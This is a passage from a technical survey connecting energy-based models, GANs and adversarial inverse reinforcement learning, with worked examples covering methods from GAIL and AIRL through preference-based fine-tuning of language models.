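so it raises the energy of generated images only up to a margin m. The generator simply minimises its average energy. Dai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed generator, the best energy is 0 wherever real samples are more common than generated ones and m wherever they are less common. This tells the generator where to move but not how probable an image is. At the equilibrium, where the two distributions are equal, any value between 0 and m is optimal at each data point.

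Adding an entropy term to an ordinary GAN does not solve the problem either. The generator's entropy doesn't appear in the discriminator's loss, so the best discriminator still depends only on the ratio p/q. Its output can preserve information about p only if the generator fails to match the data. This argument doesn't apply to the structured discriminator, because E does not become flat when the discriminator's output does.

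Dai and colleagues used ordinary generators, so they too had to approximate the entropy. One approximation pushes each generated sample away from the average of its nearest neighbours in the batch. The other trains an extra network to predict the noise input from the generated sample. If the generator maps many noise inputs to the same image, the predictions are poor and the loss increases.

They tested both on simple two-dimensional distributions. All the models produced good samples, including an ordinary GAN and a version without entropy, but only the two with entropy learned energies that followed the density. On a mixture of two Gaussians with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, however, the noise-guessing version wrongly gave the rarer Gaussian the lower energy, while the nearest-neighbour version got the weights right. The experiments on natural images still used the noise-guessing version, because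 nearest neighbours rely on ordinary distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between large images.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, that version had an Inception score of 7.07, compared with 6.74 without the entropy term. The score is higher when a classifier recognises a clear object in each image and many kinds of object overall, but it doesn't measure the energy function. The evidence about energies in higher dimensions comes from ranking handwritten 1s by energy. The lowest-energy images looked like the average digit, and the highest-energy ones were strongly tilted or unusually thick or thin.

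### The cost of a generator that lags behind

Dai and Du derive the entropy-regularised game from maximum likelihood. For any generator,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[E_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[E_\theta] + H(q) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log p_\theta] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The generator maximises this quantity, which reduces the divergence between q and the model. The energy function minimises it, either by fitting the data better, which lowers the first term on the right, or by moving the model away from the generator, which increases the divergence. The second way lowers the loss without improving the likelihood, so the quality of the energy function depends on how closely the generator matches the model.

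Importance weights or a structured discriminator correct for this mismatch, but both require the generator's density. The entropy game needs only a way to increase the generator's entropy. Most later methods have used the entropy game or an approximation to it, because the most capable image generators don't have a density that is easy to compute.

Dai and Du also warn against interpreting the critic of a Wasserstein GAN as an energy. The GAN trains its critic to have a high average on real data and a low average on generated data, while limiting how steep it can be. The loss looks like the likelihood gradient, but the generator has no entropy term and so doesn't sample from the distribution that the critic would define. After training, a properly learned energy can rank samples, guide a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo that improve a generated image, or be added to another energy to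 combine their requirements.

### Flow contrastive estimation

The closest realisation of the 2016 proposal is flow contrastive estimation, by Gao and colleagues. It uses the structured discriminator D = p_θ/(p_θ + q), with an energy-based model as p_θ and the normalising flow Glow as q. The two models share one objective:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

The energy-based model maximises V and the flow minimises it. The energy-based model's half is the 2016 discriminator loss with the sign reversed. The flow's half differs from the 2016 generator loss, and not only because it uses log(1 − D) instead of the log-odds. The flow's density appears inside D, so the average over real data also depends on the flow and contributes to its gradient. The derivative of V with respect to the flow's density at a point x is

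$$\log(1-D(x)) + \frac{p_\theta(x)-p(x)}{p_\theta(x)+q(x)}$$

The first term is the one an ordinary GAN would use. The second lowers V when the flow puts more density where the energy-based model underestimates the data. If the energy-based model is correct, the second term is zero and the flow minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

For example, three samples might have data probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the energy-based model and the flow both assign each a probability of one third. The flow already matches the model, so the 2016 generator loss leaves it unchanged until the energy changes. Under the shared objective, the second term is −0.4, 0.05 and 0.35 for the three samples, so the flow immediately moves probability to the first. This objective lets the flow learn from the data directly as well as through the energy, which may make training more robust when the energy is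 poor.

Gao and colleagues first used Glow, a flow model trained by maximum likelihood, as a fixed noise distribution, but the energy-based model could still distinguish Glow's images from real ones. They therefore trained both models, updating the energy-based model until its classification accuracy rose above 50%, then the flow model until that accuracy fell below 50%.

In two dimensions, the 4-layer energy-based model fitted the data better than Glow, which had the equivalent of 30 layers. This supports the 2016 argument that a flexible energy is easier to design than an equally flexible generator with a known density. On a mixture of eight Gaussians, where the true density is known, the energy-based model also had a lower error than one trained by noise-contrastive estimation with Gaussian noise.

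Real images have no known density to compare with, so Gao and colleagues tested the energy network's features instead. They trained the network without labels on photographs of house numbers, then used its features to classify the digits. With 1,000 labelled examples, the error was 27.1% for flow contrastive estimation and 45.0% for Kim and Bengio's method using the same energy network. With 4,000, the errors were 22.1% and 27.4%. Flow contrastive estimation did better, but good features do not prove that the energies are accurate.

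In a separate experiment that used some labels during training, Gao and colleagues first trained the energy-based model for 50,000 iterations against a fixed Glow, then trained the two jointly. With 500 labels, the joint phase reduced the classification error from 9.4% to 7.1%, though some of that gain may come from longer training.

Xu notes two drawbacks of the method. The second model takes up memory, and the adversarial procedure needs careful tuning. The flow must also be invertible. Diffusion models avoid that constraint, but their density takes more computation to evaluate.

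### Diffusion models as learned samplers

A diffusion model normally learns to remove noise from an image in about 1,000 steps. Using only 10 steps is much faster, but the intermediate images then differ from those seen in training, and quality drops. Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*, compare ordinary diffusion training to behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's action in each state and becomes unreliable in unfamiliar states. They instead learn an energy function from real images and train a short diffusion process to reach low-energy images by any path.

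Generating an image by gradual denoising is again a control problem. The state is a partly denoised image, the action is the next, cleaner image, and the energy is a cost that applies only to the final image. The sampler should minimise the average energy of its final images minus their entropy. Computing that entropy would require adding up the probabilities of all the paths that could lead to the same image.

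Yoon and colleagues replace this objective with an upper bound. They compare the probabilities of whole denoising paths, x₀ to x_T, and assume that each earlier image is a Gaussian perturbation of the one after it. The sampler, written π, then minimises the average of

$$E_\theta(x_T) + \lambda\sum_{t}\log\pi(x_{t+1}\mid x_t) + \lambda\sum_{t}\frac{\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2}{2s_t^2}$$

where λ sets the weight of the entropy and s_t is the assumed size of a step. The first sum rewards randomness in each step and the second discourages large jumps. Every step adds Gaussian noise, so its entropy depends only on the noise level, which the sampler can learn. A value network predicts the remaining cost from any partly denoised image. Each step can therefore learn from the value of the next image, with no need to backpropagate through the whole path.

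The energy update again uses the difference between the average energies of real and generated images, with a penalty on large energies. It uses neither importance weights nor a structured discriminator, because the sampler's density is too hard to compute. Despite its name, the method is closer in this respect to Kim and Bengio's than to the 2016 proposal.

Removing the entropy term shows what it contributes. The table uses FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. AUC is the probability that the energy function ranks a random abnormal example above a random normal one, so chance level is 50%.

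| Test | What it measures | Without entropy | With entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Gaussians, distance from the data (lower is better) | Samples | 0.074 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 in 10 steps, FID (lower is better) | Samples | 3.77 | 3.19 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels in 10 steps, FID (lower is better) | Samples | 2.72 | 2.68 |
| Eight Gaussians, data against uniform noise, AUC | Energy | 70.7% | 89.8% |
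| Photographs of defective objects, AUC | Energy | 67.9% | 97.0% |

Entropy makes a large difference to the energy but only a modest one to the samples, as Dai and colleagues' theory predicts. A generator can match the data even when the discriminator becomes flat. The energy is nearly perfect on the eight Gaussians, where the best possible AUC is about 90.6%. The weight λ still needs tuning, because raising it from 0.1 to 1 made the sampler produce almost entirely noise, which increased the samples' distance from the data to 1.03.

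On CIFAR-10, the 10-step sampler reached an FID of 3.19, slightly better than the original 1,000-step model's 3.21. The derivation doesn't fully account for this result. For images, Yoon and colleagues replaced the step costs in the value network's target with a fixed schedule that makes the value fall steadily over time, much like the progress penalty in guided cost learning. Removing the schedule worsened the FID to 5.18, a larger change than removing the entropy.

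### Covering modes and seeking them

The 2016 paper's second idea applies when the generator is too simple to match the data. It follows from the difference between KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) in the earlier obstacle example.

Suppose the data consist of two phrases, "New York" and "Los Angeles", each half of the time, and the generator has to choose its first and second words independently. Maximum likelihood gives each word its correct frequency of one half, so the generator produces all four combinations equally often, and half of its output is "New Angeles" or "Los York". Always producing "New York" would avoid these errors, but it would give "Los Angeles" zero likelihood, so maximum likelihood rules it out. This behavior is called mode covering, in which the generator gives probability to everything in the data even if it also gives much of it to phrases that aren't there.

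Now suppose an energy function scores both words together and learns probabilities of 49% for each real phrase and 1% for each wrong one. A generator trained on that energy minimises KL(q‖p_θ), which is 1.27 for an even mixture of the four phrases and 0.71 for always producing "New York". Training therefore favours the single phrase, a behaviour called mode seeking, and the generator never produces "Los Angeles".

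The benefit depends on the energy function being more flexible than the generator. Even if fitted by maximum likelihood, an energy that scored each word separately would give "New Angeles" the same probability as "New York", and the generator would learn the same mistake. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that the energy must be more flexible and expect that it often will be.

"A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models" gives a further reason to use adversarial training for models that build a sample piece by piece. Maximum likelihood trains such a model to predict the next piece after a correct beginning. When the model generates, an early mistake puts it in a situation it never saw in training, where another mistake is more likely. An adversarially trained generator learns from its own samples, including the mistakes in them.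 The paper's evidence comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which had succeeded on tasks where behavioural cloning failed. This evidence transfers only partly, because a robot that practises also learns how its environment responds, and a text or image generator has no environment to learn about.

### Comparisons with maximum likelihood

A direct test would train the same generator by maximum likelihood and against a structured discriminator, then compare both its samples and its likelihood on new data. Flow contrastive estimation comes close. Gao and colleagues evaluated Glow before and after adversarial training on house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces (CelebA), all at 32 × 32 pixels. Bits per dimension measure how improbable the model finds new images, averaged over every colour value, and lower is better for both measures:

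| Dataset | FID, maximum likelihood | FID, adversarial | Bits per dimension, maximum likelihood | Bits per dimension, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41.70 | 20.19 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.99 | 37.30 | 3.35 | 3.45 |
| CelebA | 23.32 | 12.21 | 3.49 | 3.54 |

Adversarial training roughly halved the FID on two datasets and lowered it by a fifth on the third. The likelihoods became slightly worse on all three, as expected from the argument about mode seeking. These small differences add up over a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an extra 0.10 bits per value makes a typical image about 2^307 times less probable.

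This is good evidence that adversarial training can improve the samples of a generator with a known density, but weaker evidence for the 2016 method. The flow started from its maximum-likelihood solution, and its objective included a term that trains it directly on the data, so the results don't show what the 2016 generator loss would do alone. They also don't show an advantage over an ordinary discriminator, because DCGAN, a standard GAN whose generator has no density, had almost the same FIDs (21.40, 37.70 and 12.50) as the adversarially trained flow.

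The energy-based model had the best likelihoods, at 2.15, 3.27 and 3.40 bits per dimension. Gao and colleagues advise caution because these figures rely on the learned value of log Z. On CIFAR-10, the advantage over Glow trained by maximum likelihood would disappear if the learned log Z were too low by about 170, or roughly 2% of the magnitude of a typical log density.

Earlier comparisons on flows used unrestricted discriminators. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, and Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2018), in *Flow-GAN*, trained the same kind of flow both by maximum likelihood and against a Wasserstein critic. In the *Flow-GAN* experiments, adversarial training gave good samples but worse likelihoods than a simple mixture model that memorised the training images. Combining the two objectives gave both good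 samples and good likelihoods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, likelihood fell only slightly. Their maximum-likelihood starting point and the extra term in their objective may both have helped, but no experiment separates these from the effect of the structured discriminator.

Yoon and colleagues' results also bear on mode seeking, though their discriminator is not structured. They report precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generator could plausibly have produced. On ImageNet, the original 79-step diffusion model had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.67. Adversarial fine-tuning for 10 steps raised precision to 0.78 but lowered recall to 0.57, the expected trade-off between realism and variety. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since recall rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on CIFAR-10.

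Direct discriminative optimization, the 2025 method of Zheng and colleagues described earlier, does use a structured discriminator, and it improved the images from generators trained by likelihood-based methods. But that discriminator compares the generator being improved with a frozen copy of itself. No separate generator learns to follow an energy, so the method is closer to noise-contrastive estimation with a very good noise model. When its scaling factor β is 0.1, the ideal result multiplies the frozen copy's density by the tenth power of p/q, so an image that the copy produces 10% too rarely would become about 2.9 times as probable, before normalisation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from exaggerating the difference between the data and the frozen copy rather than from matching the data more closely.

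Finn and colleagues had particular hopes for text, but the results there have been discouraging. They cite an early text GAN by Yu and colleagues, which relied heavily on maximum-likelihood pretraining. It used an unrestricted discriminator even though the generator's probabilities were available. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Caccia and colleagues compared several text GANs with models trained only by maximum likelihood. They varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable words. Lowering it improves quality at the expense of variety, without adversarial training. The maximum-likelihood models did better than the GANs across the whole range of quality and variety.

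These text GANs didn't use the structured discriminator, so they don't test it directly, but they weaken the general argument for adversarial training of text generators. An autoregressive model can learn that "York" follows "New", so it doesn't have the limitation that makes mode seeking attractive in the two-phrase example. Lowering the temperature would not have helped the generator in that example, because its words are equally probable at any temperature.

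## Later methods for learning rewards adversarially

Adversarial methods for learning rewards usually train a policy whose action probabilities are easy to compute, but not all of them give those probabilities to the discriminator. This choice determines whether a usable reward remains once the policy matches the expert.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

GAIL appeared shortly before the equivalence paper. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should learn a cost when the real aim is usually to imitate the expert. They started from causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty ψ on the cost:

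$$\max_c\Big\{-\psi(c) + \min_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - H(\pi)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c]\Big\}$$

Here H is the causal entropy, and ρ is a policy's occupancy measure, meaning how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Ho and Ermon proved that a policy π trained on the resulting cost minimises −H(π) plus a measure, set by the penalty ψ, of the difference between ρ_π and the expert's ρ_E. With a constant penalty, the policy matches the expert's occupancy exactly. But a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most states and actions, so a policy that matched the demonstrations exactly would have to avoid all of those.

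GAIL uses a softer penalty, which requires c to be negative and equals the expert's average of −c − log(1 − exp(c)). Substituting it cancels the two averages of c over the expert's behaviour. With D = 1 − exp(c), the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where λ sets the weight of the entropy. This is the original GAN game with an entropy bonus, and the policy's cost is log(1 − D).

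Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 steps each. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

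### The cost that GAIL's policy optimises

Finn and colleagues argue that GANs optimise the same objective as MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning, so GAIL must train its policy on a MaxEnt cost, though this cost stays implicit in the discriminator and cannot be recovered. Their proof doesn't support the claim about GAIL's policy, because it requires a structured discriminator and a generator loss that sums two terms. GAIL's discriminator is unrestricted, and its policy is trained on only one of those terms, log(1 − D).

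Ho and Ermon's derivation supports a weaker version of the claim. At λ = 1, GAIL's cost solves a causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning problem with a penalty that changes the solution.

Take the earlier one-step task, in which the expert chooses the first of two actions 75% of the time. MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning without a penalty makes the second action's cost higher by log 3, or 1.10. Solving GAIL's game exactly gives:

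| Entropy weight λ | Policy's probability of the first action | Extra cost of the second action | Extra cost divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.001 | 0.7496 | 0.0011 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.713 | 0.091 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At λ = 1, the policy imitates the expert poorly and the cost difference is only a third of the MaxEnt value. At λ = 0, the policy imitates the expert exactly, but the final cost is flat. With a small positive λ, the policy is nearly right, and so is the cost after dividing it by λ. The cost is therefore recoverable in principle, contrary to the 2016 paper. But at λ = 0.001, the discriminator's outputs for the two actions differ by only about 0.0005, which a trained network is unlikely to capture reliably.

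Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, where a value of 0.001 helped slightly. On the other eight tasks, the cost at an exact equilibrium therefore contains no information about the expert's preferences. Fitting a value function afterwards does not recover the missing reward either. Kang shows that matching occupancies constrains only averages of the value function's errors, so positive errors in some states can cancel negative ones in others.

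### Which divergence each method minimises

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, compared imitation methods by what their policies minimise when the discriminator is optimal. In the table, d_E is the expert's distribution over states:

| Method | Policy's objective |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Average of KL(π_E‖π) over states drawn from d_E |
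| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence between ρ_π and ρ_E, minus λH(π) |
| AIRL | KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) |
| FAIRL, their own variant of AIRL | KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) |

They credit the 2016 paper with showing how adversarial training could recover a MaxEnt reward and train the corresponding policy at the same time. They describe AIRL as a practical implementation of that method, but moving from trajectories to single steps changes the objective. AIRL's divergence splits into two parts:

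$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_E) = \mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

With a trajectory discriminator, the transition probabilities cancel, so only the second part remains, summed over time steps. AIRL also directly penalises a policy for visiting states at the wrong frequency.

The difference between AIRL and GAIL in the table comes from the policy's reward, not from the form of the discriminator. With an unrestricted discriminator, a policy rewarded with log D − log(1 − D) also minimises KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E). Subtracting log π inside the discriminator therefore doesn't change what an ideally trained policy minimises, but it does affect the course of training and whether one can recover a reward from the discriminator afterwards. *f-IRL* (2020) includes the unrestricted version in its comparison and notes that it recovers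 no reward.

Ghasemipour and colleagues investigated why adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning when demonstrations are scarce. Adversarial methods might do better because they match the expert's states as well as its actions, or because they tend to use mode-seeking divergences. They used FAIRL to try to separate these explanations, because it matches states but uses the same direction of KL divergence as behavioural cloning. From experiments on simulated control tasks, they concluded that matching states contributes most.

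FAIRL's reward makes this a less clean test than it seems. The reward is −h exp(h), where h is the discriminator's log-odds. Its average over the policy's samples equals −KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) up to a constant factor, but the reward changes with the policy, and a reinforcement learning step treats it as fixed.

In the two-action example, suppose the current policy chooses each action half the time. FAIRL then gives the first action a reward of −0.61 and the second 0.35, so a policy update with these rewards held fixed makes the expert's preferred action *less* likely. AIRL's rewards, 0.41 and −0.69, make it more likely. For the forward divergence, the correct fixed reward would be exp(h), which is 1.5 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. Comparisons with FAIRL are weak evidence that matching states is important, although this is plausible for other reasons, including the compounding errors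 of behavioural cloning.

### A discriminator made from two policies

A structured discriminator contains a learned density and the generator's known density. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020), by Paul Barde and colleagues, makes the learned density a policy too. Let π_old be the policy that produced the latest samples and π̃ the one being trained. For whole trajectories, the log-odds are

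$$\log\frac{D(\tau)}{1-D(\tau)} = \sum_t\big[\log\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

The transition probabilities cancel as before, and both densities are normalised, so the discriminator needs no Z. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run π_old and collect trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish them from the demonstrations, changing only π̃.
3. Copy π̃ into π_old.

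The independence result from 2016 explains why this works. If π_old gives some probability to everything the expert does, the best learned density is the expert's, so the best π̃ is the expert's policy. The discriminator step then also solves the generator's problem, so no reinforcement learning step is needed. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis that reprints the paper, says that removing this step halves the implementation and computational burden, and that the method is competitive with common imitation methods on a variety of tasks.

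This is self-contrastive estimation, Goodfellow's 2014 scheme of copying the model into the generator, applied to policies. Each round therefore starts with half the likelihood gradient, which for a policy is the behavioural cloning gradient. With only one gradient step per round, the method would on average be behavioural cloning with half the learning rate. It uses the policy's behaviour in the environment only on later steps within a round, when D varies between trajectories.

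Applying the same formula to single steps would bring back AIRL's problem with state frequencies in a different form. AIRL's score f can include the ratio of the expert's state frequency to the policy's, but π̃ cannot, because its probabilities must sum to one in every state. Suppose the expert visits a state four times as often as π_old and chooses the first of two actions there 75% of the time, while π_old chooses each action half the time. The best π̃ then chooses the first action only 69% of the time. The error disappears once the state frequencies match.

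The method is also less useful for learning rewards. The only term that could serve as a reward is log π̃, which equals the expert's advantage at the optimum and so transfers badly to new environments.

### Extensions of AIRL

Work that keeps a separate reward now usually starts from AIRL. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2016 paper with recasting MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning as a GAN, and Dai and Du credit that paper with the form of the discriminator.

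Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon proposed multi-agent AIRL in 2019. It gives each agent its own structured discriminator, in which the learned score can depend on everyone's actions and the known density is that agent's own action probability. With several agents, the best action for one depends on what the others do, so there is no single optimal policy from which to infer a reward. The method therefore assumes an equilibrium in which each agent responds to the others randomly, with higher-reward actions more likely.

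Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, found that ordinary AIRL learned a poor reward for two-player limit Texas hold'em. Poker is hard for it because players can't see each other's cards and payoffs come only at the end of a hand. Hybrid-AIRL keeps AIRL's discriminator and changes three other things:

- The policy's loss includes a behavioural cloning term with weight α.
- If the true rewards of the demonstrated steps are available, the learned reward is also fitted to them, with weight β.
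- Gaussian noise perturbs the policy's actions before the discriminator sees them, so that it still sees some poor actions after the policy has become good.

The policy thus minimises a mixture of KL(π‖p_θ) and the maximum-likelihood loss, which the 2016 paper presented as alternatives.

For poker, Silue and colleagues used records of online games with over a million state-action pairs, but no true rewards. After learning a reward, they trained a new agent on it with deep Q-learning and played it against an agent trained on the game's actual payoffs. The scores are in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, per hand:

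| Source of the new agent's reward | Average result against the payoff-trained agent |
|---|---|
| AIRL | −693 ± 34 |
| Hybrid-AIRL | +96 ± 14 |

Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. The opponent was probably not strong, since the agents trained against random moves, but the gap between the two learned rewards is large. The gap is also evidence about the rewards themselves, because a separate agent learned from each one.

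In the simpler MountainCar task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right and nowhere favoured coasting, so a new agent trained on it never learned to rock. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favoured each of the three actions in some part of the state space. A small cloning weight α, around 0.1, was enough for a large improvement in this task, while α = 1 removed the adversarial game and hurt performance. Silue and colleagues note that the α that produces the best imitating policy may not produce the best reward for training a new agent.

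The added noise introduces an error into the learned score if the structured discriminator still subtracts the unperturbed log π. Hybrid-AIRL also uses a reward that depends on both state and action, without AIRL's shaping term. Silue and colleagues say this reward is not guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics.

### Methods that drop the game

Some researchers kept the MaxEnt model of the expert but gave up adversarial training because of concerns about stability, computation or access to the environment. *f-IRL* argues that adversarial methods have poorer convergence guarantees than following an analytical gradient of the divergence. In 2020, Oleg Arenz and Gerhard Neumann argued that treating imitation as a saddle-point problem can make training unstable, and that the existing convergence results cover only small policy updates. They also showed that AIRL is an instance of their non-adversarial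 formulation, which gives it stronger guarantees and means that its structured discriminator doesn't have to be interpreted as part of a game.

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids both the discriminator and repeated simulation by learning a Q-function instead of a reward. Any Q defines a causal-entropy policy π_Q and its value function V, by the formulas given earlier. It also defines a reward for which that policy is optimal:

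$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

IQ-Learn then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_Q] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\psi(r_Q)]$$

where ψ penalises large rewards and κ is its weight. Kang shows that, for an unlimited supply of demonstrations, the first two terms add up to the average of log π_Q(a|s) over the expert's steps. That is the objective of behavioural cloning, so the dynamics affect the solution only through the penalty.

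The first two terms also leave the reward ambiguous, because adding any function of the state to Q doesn't change them. The penalty selects one of the possible rewards, which may not be the expert's. In the two-action task, with ψ(r) = r²/4 and κ = 1, the learned rewards are 0.19 and −0.56. Their difference is 0.75 instead of 1.10, and the policy chooses the first action 68% of the time. The penalty sets the average reward under the expert to zero, which is a convention, but it also makes the imitation less accurate.

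Implicit behavioural cloning is simpler still. Dai and Du describe it as fitting an energy for actions in each state by ranking NCE, with incorrect actions drawn uniformly from the action space. It needs no dynamics, policy samples or reinforcement learning, but it must search for a low-energy action at every step. Like the advantage, the learned energy is specific to the original environment.

Maximum-likelihood methods keep an explicit reward. Zeng and colleagues' 2022 algorithm takes one policy improvement step for each reward update, which avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem each time. It estimates the model term of the likelihood gradient from the current policy's trajectories, without importance weights or a classifier. A 2023 version uses only recorded data. According to Kang, it fits a model of the transitions, finds the best policy for the current reward within that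 model, and then adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from relying on states that the data don't cover. Errors in the transition model still affect the reward, and the model is hard to learn in high dimensions.

Adversarial methods can also be adapted to recorded data by reweighting it to represent the current policy. ValueDICE, an offline relative of GAIL, improved on behavioural cloning, but a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, cited by Kang, attributed the improvement entirely to differences in network architecture and regularisation.

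The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It estimated travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and improved overall route quality by 16–24%. Because each turn on a road network leads to a predictable place, a planner can find good routes for a candidate reward directly, which removes the main reason for training an adversarial sampler.

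### Language models

Language models fit the assumptions of the 2016 paper unusually well. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and adding that token changes the state deterministically. Like other autoregressive models, they can also compute the probability of responses they did not generate. The only complication is that each prompt x is a different starting state and needs its own normaliser, Z(x).

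Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes Z(x). Direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method for learning from human preferences, uses this cancellation. Dai and Du explain that if the best policy π* maximises reward minus λ times its KL divergence from a reference model π₀, then

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

where y is a response. The language model's own likelihoods can then replace a separate reward network.

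Self-play fine-tuning, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to demonstrations. Each human-written response y is paired with a response y′ from the model's previous version, q. The current model π_θ gives the following probability that y is the human one:

$$\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{q(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

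After training on many pairs, π_θ becomes the new q and the process repeats. With λ = 1, this is ranking NCE with one noise sample, so it is closely related to the original guided cost learning loss. As in adversarial soft advantage fitting, the learned density is the policy, and the first gradient step of each round is on average proportional to a step of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Smaller values of λ bring back the dependence on the generator seen in direct discriminative optimisation. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the error in the log-ratio of any two responses' probabilities by 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 1 the error disappears after one round, while at λ = 0.5 it changes sign but keeps its size. For example, if people choose the first of two responses 75% of the time and the model starts at 50%, it moves to 90%, then back to 50%. Below 0.5 the error grows with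 each round, so each round has to stop well before its optimum.

Other methods train a separate reward that does not use likelihoods. Generative adversarial distillation, which Tianzhu Ye and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a student model to imitate a teacher whose text is available but whose probabilities are not. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's using only the text, and the student uses this score as a reward for reinforcement learning. A structured discriminator could still be used without the teacher's probabilities, because it needs only the density of the generator, which here is the student, and the student can compute its own probability for any response the teacher wrote.

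One obstacle, as with images, is the size of the log densities. If the log-probability per token averages −1, a separate reward network would have to reproduce a log-probability of about −500 for a 500-token response. Dai and Du's residual energy-based model, which multiplies a known base distribution by a learned correction, suggests a remedy. If the model of the expert is π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y))/Z(x), with the pretrained model as π₀, the log-odds become

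$$r(x,y) - \log Z(x) - \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The network now only has to learn how the expert differs from the pretrained model. If the policy's log-probabilities have risen by an average of 0.01 per token, the subtracted term for the same response is 5 instead of −500. With these log-odds as its reward, the policy maximises r minus its KL divergence from π₀, which is the standard form of objective for training language models on human preferences.
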